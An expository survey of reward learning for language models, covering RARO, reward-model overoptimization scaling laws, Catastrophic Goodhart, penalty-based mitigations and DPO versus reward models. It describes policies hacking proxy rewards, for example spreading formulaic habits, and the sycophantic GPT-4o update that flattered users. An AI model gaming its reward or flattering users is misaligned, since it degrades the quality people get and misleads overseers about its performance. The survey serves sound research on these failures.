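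One language model plays both roles. As the policy, it writes out its reasoning and then an answer. As the critic, it sees the question with the expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either names the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. GRPO trains both roles together, with these rewards in the mathematics tasks:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
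|---|---|---|
| Names the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Names the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The tie option deals with the vanishing signal. A critic that can't tell the answers apart would average a reward of 0.5 by guessing, so it does better by declaring a tie. The policy then receives a fixed 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. After about 150 steps, the critic was declaring ties in around 70% of cases.

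The policy can also exploit these rewards. If its answer is correct and the critic labels the comparison a tie, the policy earns 0.6. A wrong answer would earn more on average if the critic labelled it as the expert's more than 60% of the time.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5's solutions serve as the expert answers. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. For poetry, the expert answers were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each. In the results below, the policies are Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for DeepMath and poetry.

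| Method | Countdown accuracy | DeepMath accuracy | Poems preferred to the human poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT with added explanations | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RL-Logit | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RLVR, with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | not applicable |

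The DPO runs treated the expert's answer as preferred and the policy's as rejected. RL-Logit rewards the policy's reasoning according to how probable it makes the expert's answer.

RARO beat every method that had no answer checker. It trailed RLVR by about three points on Countdown and by nearly nine on DeepMath, where judging an answer is often as hard as finding it.

Some of the gain over SFT comes from letting the model reason at length. When Cai and colleagues limited the reasoning to 256 tokens on Countdown, RARO scored 33.1%, below SFT's 40.7%. With 4,096 tokens, RARO reached 61.3%, while SFT did not improve. Comparing RARO with RL-Logit is a better test of the critic, because both train the model's reasoning by reinforcement learning. RARO scored 8.2 points higher than RL-Logit on DeepMath.

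The poetry result is the closest to human judgement, but GPT-5, not people, judged the poems. The policy's win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred its poem, rose with model size from 7.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 25.0% at 7 billion. Even the higher rate is low, as one would expect from a method that aims to match its references.

Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. The full method scored 41.3% and SFT scored 35.7%. Without written reasoning, the critic declared a tie every time and accuracy fell to 35.9%. Accuracy fell to 36.9% with a critic that judged one answer at a time, to 38.6% without the tie option, and to 39.4% with separate models for the two roles. The last two drops are small given an uncertainty of about 1.9 points on each figure.

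The largest drop, to 35.4%, came from removing the replay buffer, a store of the policy's past answers that normally supplies half of the critic's training pairs. Without it, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues think the policy was cycling through old tricks that the critic had forgotten because it was trained only on the latest outputs.

RARO's critic was still useful after training, unlike the ideal discriminator. When the 7-billion-parameter model generated 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose one through a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

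RARO's training steps took 15% longer than RLVR's on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and RARO needed more steps because the critic also had to learn. On poetry, the rewards for both the model and the critic swung up and down during training, although the score on held-out prompts rose overall.

### Keeping the critic in step

If the critic learns too slowly, the policy can exploit it. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that one discriminator update per policy update can leave the reward noisy and open to hacking. To prevent this, it makes several discriminator updates per policy update, keeps a replay buffer, and caps extreme rewards.

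*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds a discriminator's score to the reward of a model that plays chords, and notes that a constantly changing reward destabilizes training. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator gets one update for every five policy updates, to match the two networks' learning speeds. The right ratio probably depends on how fast each network learns.

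Developers also need to know what the critic currently rewards, particularly if the references have faults. Cai and colleagues say that their critic's written explanations don't give a clear set of criteria, and that it may prefer very different answers at different points in training. PARED, the method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), restricts the discriminator to named properties of a response and refits it as the policy changes. Developers can then see how much weight each property gets, but the critic can't respond to anything outside the list.

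## How far a proxy can be optimized before quality falls

Most developers freeze the reward model before they train the policy, so they have to decide when to stop training. A policy stopped too early misses improvements it could still have learned from the reward model, while one stopped too late has learned the reward model's mistakes as well. The same choice arises with a frozen discriminator or image metric. Asking people to judge every checkpoint would help, but measuring a small difference in quality takes many comparisons.

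### A model in place of the human judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by replacing the human judges with a model. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

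They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone, but the picked answers follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary ones. The KL divergence between the two is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 0.19 for n = 2 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

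One prompt in Gao and colleagues' experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". Out of 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). The gold model makes mistakes too, since the answer picked out of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, which measure how well one model stands in for another, don't capture any gap between the labels and what people really want.

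### The two curves

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's score to zero and wrote d for √KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance. These formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.)

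For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25 to keep the arithmetic easy; these values are not from the experiments.

| d | KL | Answers to choose from (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing from six answers already gives three-quarters of the largest possible gain, and choosing from 22,000 gives no more while taking thousands of times as much computation.

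The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 at a KL of 7.4 and falls to zero at a KL of 55. Whatever the values of α and β, the gain reaches zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL, compared with 4 times for best-of-n, so the decline is more gradual. The formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

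Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence from the initial model than best-of-n did for the same gain in quality. A KL of 10 may therefore be well past the peak for one method and well before it for the other. The two methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

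### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust. β fell smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, as the number of parameters grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for all sizes, so a larger proxy mainly delayed and softened the decline.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

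Policy size had little effect on how far the proxy could be optimized before quality fell. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it was better to begin with. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and both are small by today's standards.

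The KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect on quality was like that of stopping training early. This result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Decline without a separate reward model

Direct preference training has no separate score that can keep rising while quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether quality still rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC is similar to DPO, but its loss drops to zero once the margin between the two answers is large enough. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the pull towards the starting model.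 GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

Win rates rose and then fell as policies moved further from the starting model, as in Gao's experiments. When the pull towards the starting model was weak, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data. No pair had come up twice by then, so repetition can't explain the decline.

The 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin, was less prone to decline than DPO or SLiC, and showed little or none at the largest size. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with the Gemma 2 2B model and with a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

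Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But Gao's best-of-n formula, a quadratic in the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning one, so the data support the finding that win rates rise and then fall more than they support any exact equation for the curve.

This is partly because preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the starting model gives equal probability. The data contain two comparisons of A with B, and each answer is preferred once. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, and is lowest when the two are equally likely. A policy that gives A and B 50% each has the lowest loss, but so does a policy that gives them 1% each and C 98%, although nobody judged C. In a toy experiment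 with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

Win rates rose at first while the preferred summaries were losing probability, and fell only after that probability had dropped further. On this task, then, some likelihood displacement accompanied improvement. The later decline in win rates also appeared in a variant of training that corrected for length, so long answers don't fully explain it.

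### Can any proxy be safe to optimize?

Avoiding the decline altogether places heavy demands on a proxy. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Switching to the attic alone raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1, so this proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot always cleans the same rooms.

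Even that proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. If it instead cleans only the attic, on a randomly chosen half of days, both rewards average 0.5, so the proxy reward has risen and the true reward has fallen. This matters for language models because they sample their outputs. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all random policies, the only unhackable rewards are constant ones and proxies that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help. For any finite list of policies that differ in what they do, an unhackable proxy that is less than perfect always exists, but a neural network in training isn't confined to such a list.

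They call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts policies that training is very unlikely to find, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the weaker definition from *Correlated Proxies*, which counts only policies that end up worse than the reference policy, and proves that the reward functions its method repairs can't be hacked under that definition. However, a policy whose quality rises to 1.0 above the reference policy's and then falls to 0.1 above it does not count as hacked, even though it has lost most of its gain.

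### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

If nearly every proxy is hackable, developers have to limit how far the policy moves from the starting model, usually with a KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show when this penalty can fail. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that if quality is light-tailed but errors make the proxy score heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero, but essentially no more true quality than that model.

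Such a policy behaves like the starting model nearly all the time but occasionally produces an output with a huge error. Suppose it raises the total probability of outputs whose error exceeds t to 10/t. This adds about 10 to the average score, since 10/t × t = 10. The KL this requires depends on how rare those outputs were under the starting model. The table compares a heavy tail, where the starting model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², with a light one, where the probability is e^(−t).

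| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make the KL divergence arbitrarily small by producing rarer and more extreme outputs, whereas with the light tail the divergence stays near 10. In the first heavy-tailed case, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 would subtract 0.008 from a reward gain of 10.

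Kwa and colleagues prove that if a proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises quality without limit. Under slightly stronger assumptions, they find much the same division between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a high threshold.

The harmful policies exist, but training may not find them. Under the heavy tail in the table, the starting model exceeds 1,000 once in a million outputs. If the policy stayed near its starting point, a run of 5.3 million outputs, like R1-Zero's, would produce about five such outputs and almost certainly none that exceeds a million. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to end with both high reward and high KL, in which case quality may still improve.

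Two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion, were also tested for heavy tails. Scores looked roughly normally distributed for the smaller model on random tokens and for Starling on text from a chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found no extreme scores. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, with a KL divergence of about 13.

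Heavy tails therefore probably did not cause the declines in the experiments described so far. Light-tailed errors guarantee improvement only if they are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say this independence seems not to hold in practice. For example, an error that grows with answer length is never extreme for any one answer but affects more of the policy's output as answers get longer. Gao and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from their curves. They attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, because independent normal noise in the proxy would slow the score's rise but could never reverse it.

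### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

If the problem comes from unfamiliar answers, it would help to know when a reward model's score is unreliable. An ensemble is several reward models trained on the same task, and a wide spread in their scores is a sign that the scores may be unreliable. Suppose three models give one answer 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and another 4.0, 3.0 and 0.5. The second answer has the higher average (2.5 against 2.0), but the first ranks higher if training uses the lowest score or subtracts the standard deviation from the average.

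Averaging the models' scores alone also reduces noise. When quality and error are normal, independent and have equal variance, averaging four models with independent errors raises the share of any gain in proxy score that reflects real quality from half to 80%. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the share is only 62%. And if all the models have learned to give long answers higher scores, they agree with each other, so the spread of their scores doesn't reveal the bias.

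An ensemble is less useful the more its reward models have in common. Gao and colleagues mention substantial correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not transfer to human judges, and the same correlation would weaken an ensemble. Ensembles also take more compute, since developers have to train several large models and run all of them on every output.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to get an estimate of uncertainty from a single model. Where an ordinary reward model applies fixed weights to its final internal state, theirs turns that state into a probability distribution over a set of factors, none of which can be negative, and treats the weights as uncertain too. The score is

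r = θ · Φ,

where θ holds the strength of each factor in the answer and Φ holds the factors' weights. Training pushes most entries of both towards zero, so that a few factors have to explain each preference.

Limiting the model to a few factors is meant to make it drop shortcuts such as length or a favourite phrase. Duan and colleagues say that the method substantially reduces overoptimization and handles unfamiliar data better than strong baselines. But if labellers chose the longer answer most of the time, length explains their choices well, and a preference for few factors does not push the model to drop it. Neither approach can detect a bias that runs through all the data.

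### Penalties that change during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, doubt that reward models, even in combination, can stay free of exploits for a whole training run. Their method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model but corrects its score as faults appear:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs with their reward-model scores.
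2. It looks for bad habits among the higher-scoring outputs and describes at most one new habit as a penalty.
3. A smaller model checks every later output against the list of penalties.
4. Each penalty that applies takes 0.5 off the output's reward.
5. A penalty leaves the list when the sampled outputs no longer trigger it.

A reply that scores 1.2 but triggers two penalties gets a reward of 0.2, so a plainer reply that scores 0.8 and triggers none now beats it.

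Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps of 512 outputs each, once for counselling and once for short stories. The counselling reward model was trained on the judgements of clinical psychologists, and the story reward model on human preferences between stories. They estimated true quality with two outside benchmarks. MindEval simulates conversations with 50 patients, and a language model rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. EQ-Bench Creative Writing uses a language model to rate 96 stories on 22 criteria, then rescales the average to a scale of 0 to 100.

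| Training | MindEval, peak | MindEval, step 200 | EQ-Bench, peak | EQ-Bench, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the reward-model score kept rising while scores on both benchmarks fell from their peaks. Dynalize ended with lower reward-model scores but better benchmark results.

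The habits that spread were often trivial. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. About half of the drop in MindEval came from one criterion, which covers naturalness and repeated or formulaic phrasing. Clinical accuracy fell much less, from 3.66 to 3.54. Opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect how often the policy does it.

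The MindEval score still rose and then fell when Baldo and colleagues used longer conversations, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and the reward model could see the earlier replies.

They also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalty and a reply that triggered at least one, and retrained the reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so. Its accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, its reward score again rose while its MindEval score fell, and its faults were mostly new ones. Gao and colleagues had calculated that retraining the reward model periodically should raise the final gold score, but they had not tested their assumptions, and a single repair is not periodic retraining.

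The two reward models have different faults, so an answer that exploits one may not exploit the other. An ensemble of the two might have guarded against both sets of faults, but Baldo and colleagues did not test this.

Dynalize's final scores were only 0.11 and 1.6 points higher than the 3.69 and 58.9 that developers would have had if they had stopped ordinary training at its peak, but they would have needed the benchmark to know when to stop. Dynalize also lost some quality after its own peak, so it slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

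GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. Two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and put Dynalize ahead by 0.46 and 0.64 points over the last quarter of training, where GLM 5.2 had put it ahead by 0.45. No other judge rated the writing results, and people did not rate the outputs in either task.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

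A well-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

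OpenAI published no curve of quality against training, so outsiders can't tell whether a shorter run with the same rewards would have been acceptable. OpenAI's account does show how a decline can escape notice. Automated evaluations looked good, and the users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy before release, and it relied on the favourable results.

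## Whether reward models generalize better than direct preference training

Developers with a set of preference pairs can fit a reward model and train the policy on its scores, or train the policy directly on the pairs, as DPO does. In theory, both methods lead to the same policy. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equal probability, three out of four labellers prefer A, and β = 1. The best-fitting reward model scores A higher than B by log 3, or about 1.10, and the optimal policy for that reward gives answer A 75% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward is also 1.10, so the policy trained with DPO gives answer A 75% of the time too.

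In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that direct preference training and training against a reward model have the same optimum for any number of preference pairs, even if the pairs cover few of the possible answers. The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum, that the policy and the reward model can express the same reward functions, and that the policy can represent the optimum. They also note that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and that sampling from the policy adds none.

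Yet Swamy and colleagues got different results from the two approaches when they trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both. The offline version used a fixed set of human preferences. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same preferences and had the policy generate 25 summaries of each post. They then ran DPO on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Both versions started from the same model and took the same number of training steps. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, whatever share of the preference data they used.

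The cause must be something the proof leaves out. With limited data, many reward functions fit the labels equally well, and the two kinds of model may learn different ones. The models may also differ in what they can represent or in which answers they train on.

### New wording and new subjects

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that the implicit reward depends too much on the exact words of an answer. Their simplest case has answers of one token each and training that changes only the model's last layer. The gap in implicit reward between tokens a and b is then

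β[(U_a − U_b)·h − (U_a⁰ − U_b⁰)·h],

where h is the internal state after the prompt, U_a is the vector stored for token a, and the superscript 0 marks its value before training. A training pair changes only the vectors of its own two tokens. If neither a nor b occurs in the training pairs, the gap stays at zero and the implicit reward can't rank them. A model that has learned to prefer "yes" to "no" has therefore learned nothing about "certainly" and "nope".

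A separate reward model scores an answer from the network's internal state after the whole answer, and training moves its final-layer weights in the direction of the preferred answer's state minus the rejected one's. Suppose the preferred answer "yes" has the state (2, 1) and the rejected answer "no" has (−2, 1), so the direction is (4, 0). If the unseen answer "certainly" has the state (1.5, 0.5) and "nope" has (−1, 1), the score for "certainly" rises in proportion to 6 and the score for "nope" falls in proportion to 4. The preference carries over because the network already gives similar states to words with similar meanings.

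The implicit reward can rank longer answers less accurately than chance. Raising the probability of "yes" in one context lowers the probability of alternatives such as "certainly", while lowering the probability of "no" raises that of "nope". Razin and colleagues tested this by training models to prefer agreement with a statement ("A truthful reply is yes") to disagreement ("My judgement: never"). Separate reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the separate reward models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

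They then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs of chat answers or 1,000 pairs of maths solutions. The table gives the average percentage of test pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly. RewardMATH and RewardBench are benchmarks for reward models.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
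| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat | Chat, translated into French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat | Chat, translated into Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Chat | Maths (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Maths (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Chat | Code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Maths (RewardMATH) | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Maths (RewardBench) | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Chat | 48.7 | 47.5 |
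| Maths (RewardMATH) | Code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The separate reward models did better when only the wording changed, but the implicit rewards usually did as well or better when the subject changed. After training on chat, the separate reward models scored close to chance on RewardBench's maths problems, while the implicit rewards got nearly three-quarters of them right. Oddly, the implicit rewards did much worse on these problems after training on maths. They may have learned cues specific to the wording of RewardMATH, which would fit the theory. The theory doesn't explain why implicit rewards did so well on new subjects, which Razin and colleagues leave as an open question.

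Tests ruled out two other explanations for the separate models' advantage on chat. The advantage remained when the starting model was removed from the implicit reward, and when the separate reward model used the internal states after every token instead of only the last. Implicit rewards also handled new wording worse than judges that were asked whether an answer is correct. These judges answer "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" is the reward.

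A policy that ranks answers poorly can still write good ones. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used trained policies to classify preference pairs. Offline policies got 60% to 70% of the pairs right and online policies got about 50% or below, but the online policies wrote better answers. Among the offline policies, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the answers. Poor ranking by the implicit reward is therefore not enough to explain why offline DPO produces weaker policies.

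### Is judging simpler than generating?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good reward model is often simpler than a good policy. In their example of a maze, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the goal without going through a wall, while a policy has to specify which way to turn in every cell. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished summary, but a policy's probability for the next word has to account for every way the summary could continue.

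Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones. If that holds here, fitting a reward model finds a fairly simple reward, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO searches among all policies, so it needs more data to find an equally good one. With unlimited data, the reward model's advantage should disappear.

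Swamy and colleagues first looked for signs that judging summaries is in fact simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at choosing its best summary as reward models of the same size, and much larger ones were no better. They then tried to remove the advantage in two ways:

- They cut the summaries to two words, which leaves the policy almost nothing to plan. A round of online training on top of offline DPO then raised the win rate by about 1 point at most.
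- They replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many of a reference summary's words appear in the same order. A judge for this score has to know the reference, and a policy that knows the reference can simply copy it, so judging is no easier than writing. Online training gave no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO gave a slight one.

The results match the hypothesis, but the ROUGE-L test also fits the explanation based on wording. ROUGE-L scores depend on particular words, so a reward that also depends on them is no longer at a disadvantage.

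Razin and colleagues tested a related claim, that an implicit reward ranks answers poorly because the model must learn to generate correct answers before it can recognize them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on graphs with ten points. The preferred answer was always a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but very hard to find in large graphs. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the policy used to compute the implicit reward didn't produce a single correct route.

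This is possible because the implicit reward measures only the change in an answer's probability. To score correct answers higher than wrong ones by a margin δ, the policy needs to raise their probability by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 20. If the starting model produces a correct route once in a billion attempts, the trained policy can score every correct route above the wrong ones and still produce a correct one only about twice in a hundred million attempts.

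This is evidence against part of Swamy and colleagues' account, which also says that separate reward models rank unseen summaries more accurately because judging is simple. It doesn't refute their explanation of why the policies differ, since a policy that recognizes good answers but doesn't produce them is of little use. The graph task also avoids the wording problem, because correct and incorrect routes consist of the same ten numbers.

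### What a fixed dataset misses

A third explanation concerns coverage, meaning how well the answers in the data represent those the policy may give. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) measure it by C, the largest ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) between the policy's probability of giving an answer and the starting model's. If a policy gives some answer a thousand times as often as the starting model does, an error in that answer's reward can matter a thousand times as much for the policy as it did in the data. They prove that the trained policy falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the starting model's answers.

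For DPO, C has to cover every policy that training could produce, but for RLHF it only has to cover policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, no policy can raise the average score by more than 2R. The optimal policy must gain at least as much reward as it loses to the KL penalty, so its divergence is at most 2R/β, or 40 when R = 2 and β = 0.1. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C can still be very large within this limit.

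DPO has no such limit because its loss depends only on answers in the dataset. This is how, in the earlier example, 98% of the probability could go to an answer nobody had judged. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three answers, where the starting model never gives the third. A policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time can minimize the DPO loss, but RLHF could not produce that policy because its KL penalty would be infinite. Real language models give every text some probability, so in practice the penalty is finite, though it can be very large.

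If missing coverage is the problem, fresh samples should help even without labels. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, which needs no reward model and adds a KL penalty to DPO, estimated from the policy's current outputs. On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 and from 69 to 49, respectively. They report that HyPO's win rate was still lower than PPO's.

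Swamy and colleagues doubt that the penalty explains everything, because SimPO works well without explicit regularization towards the starting model. In their own experiments, the online and offline versions also used the same regularization, but their results still differed.

Tang and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea, that online training works better because it uses more varied answers. They trained small policies (770 million parameters) on four datasets with the IPO loss, and treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter model as the truth. The online policies had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence and a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues tried several settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so the comparison, if anything, favoured offline training.

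They then saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the order and trained a new policy on the result. This gave offline training the same answers and labels as online training, but it hardly helped on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, from Chatbot Arena, it nearly closed the gap with online training. Slight shuffling did no harm. Online training seems to work better because each answer is close to what the policy would write at that point in training.

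Training on better answers didn't solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues trained a new policy offline on pairs written by the final online policy and labelled by the 11-billion-parameter model. The new policy was only slightly better than the starting model and much worse than the policy that had written its data. Pairs close to the starting model's outputs worked better, probably because they resemble the data from the first stage of online training.

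### PPO against DPO

Direct comparisons of PPO and DPO have given conflicting results. PPO did worse than DPO in the experiments that introduced DPO in 2023. In 2024, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found the opposite. Song and colleagues describe its result as better performance from PPO with fresh samples than from DPO on fixed data, because PPO rules out more of the undesirable policies that also minimize the DPO loss. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), says that PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks if developers tune it carefully and sample on-policy. It cites two studies from 2024 for this, one of them *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*

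Even a fair comparison between PPO and DPO changes the training algorithm, the judge and the samples at once. The experiments by Swamy and colleagues separate these causes better, because both the online and offline versions use the DPO loss. They show that online training can have an advantage without PPO, but not how well PPO would have done.

### A separate judge or fresh samples?

Supporters of direct training can cite this result. Online DPO uses the same loss as ordinary DPO and gains much of the advantage usually credited to RLHF, so ordinary DPO's weakness seems to come from its fixed dataset rather than its loss. Developers can sample new pairs from each improved policy and have them labelled before the next round of training.

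The reply defends the DPO loss persuasively, but it doesn't show that developers can do without a separate judge. In both Swamy's and Tang's online experiments, a trained reward or preference model labelled the fresh pairs. If people labelled them instead, developers would have to pay for new human judgements in every round, which a reward model is meant to avoid.

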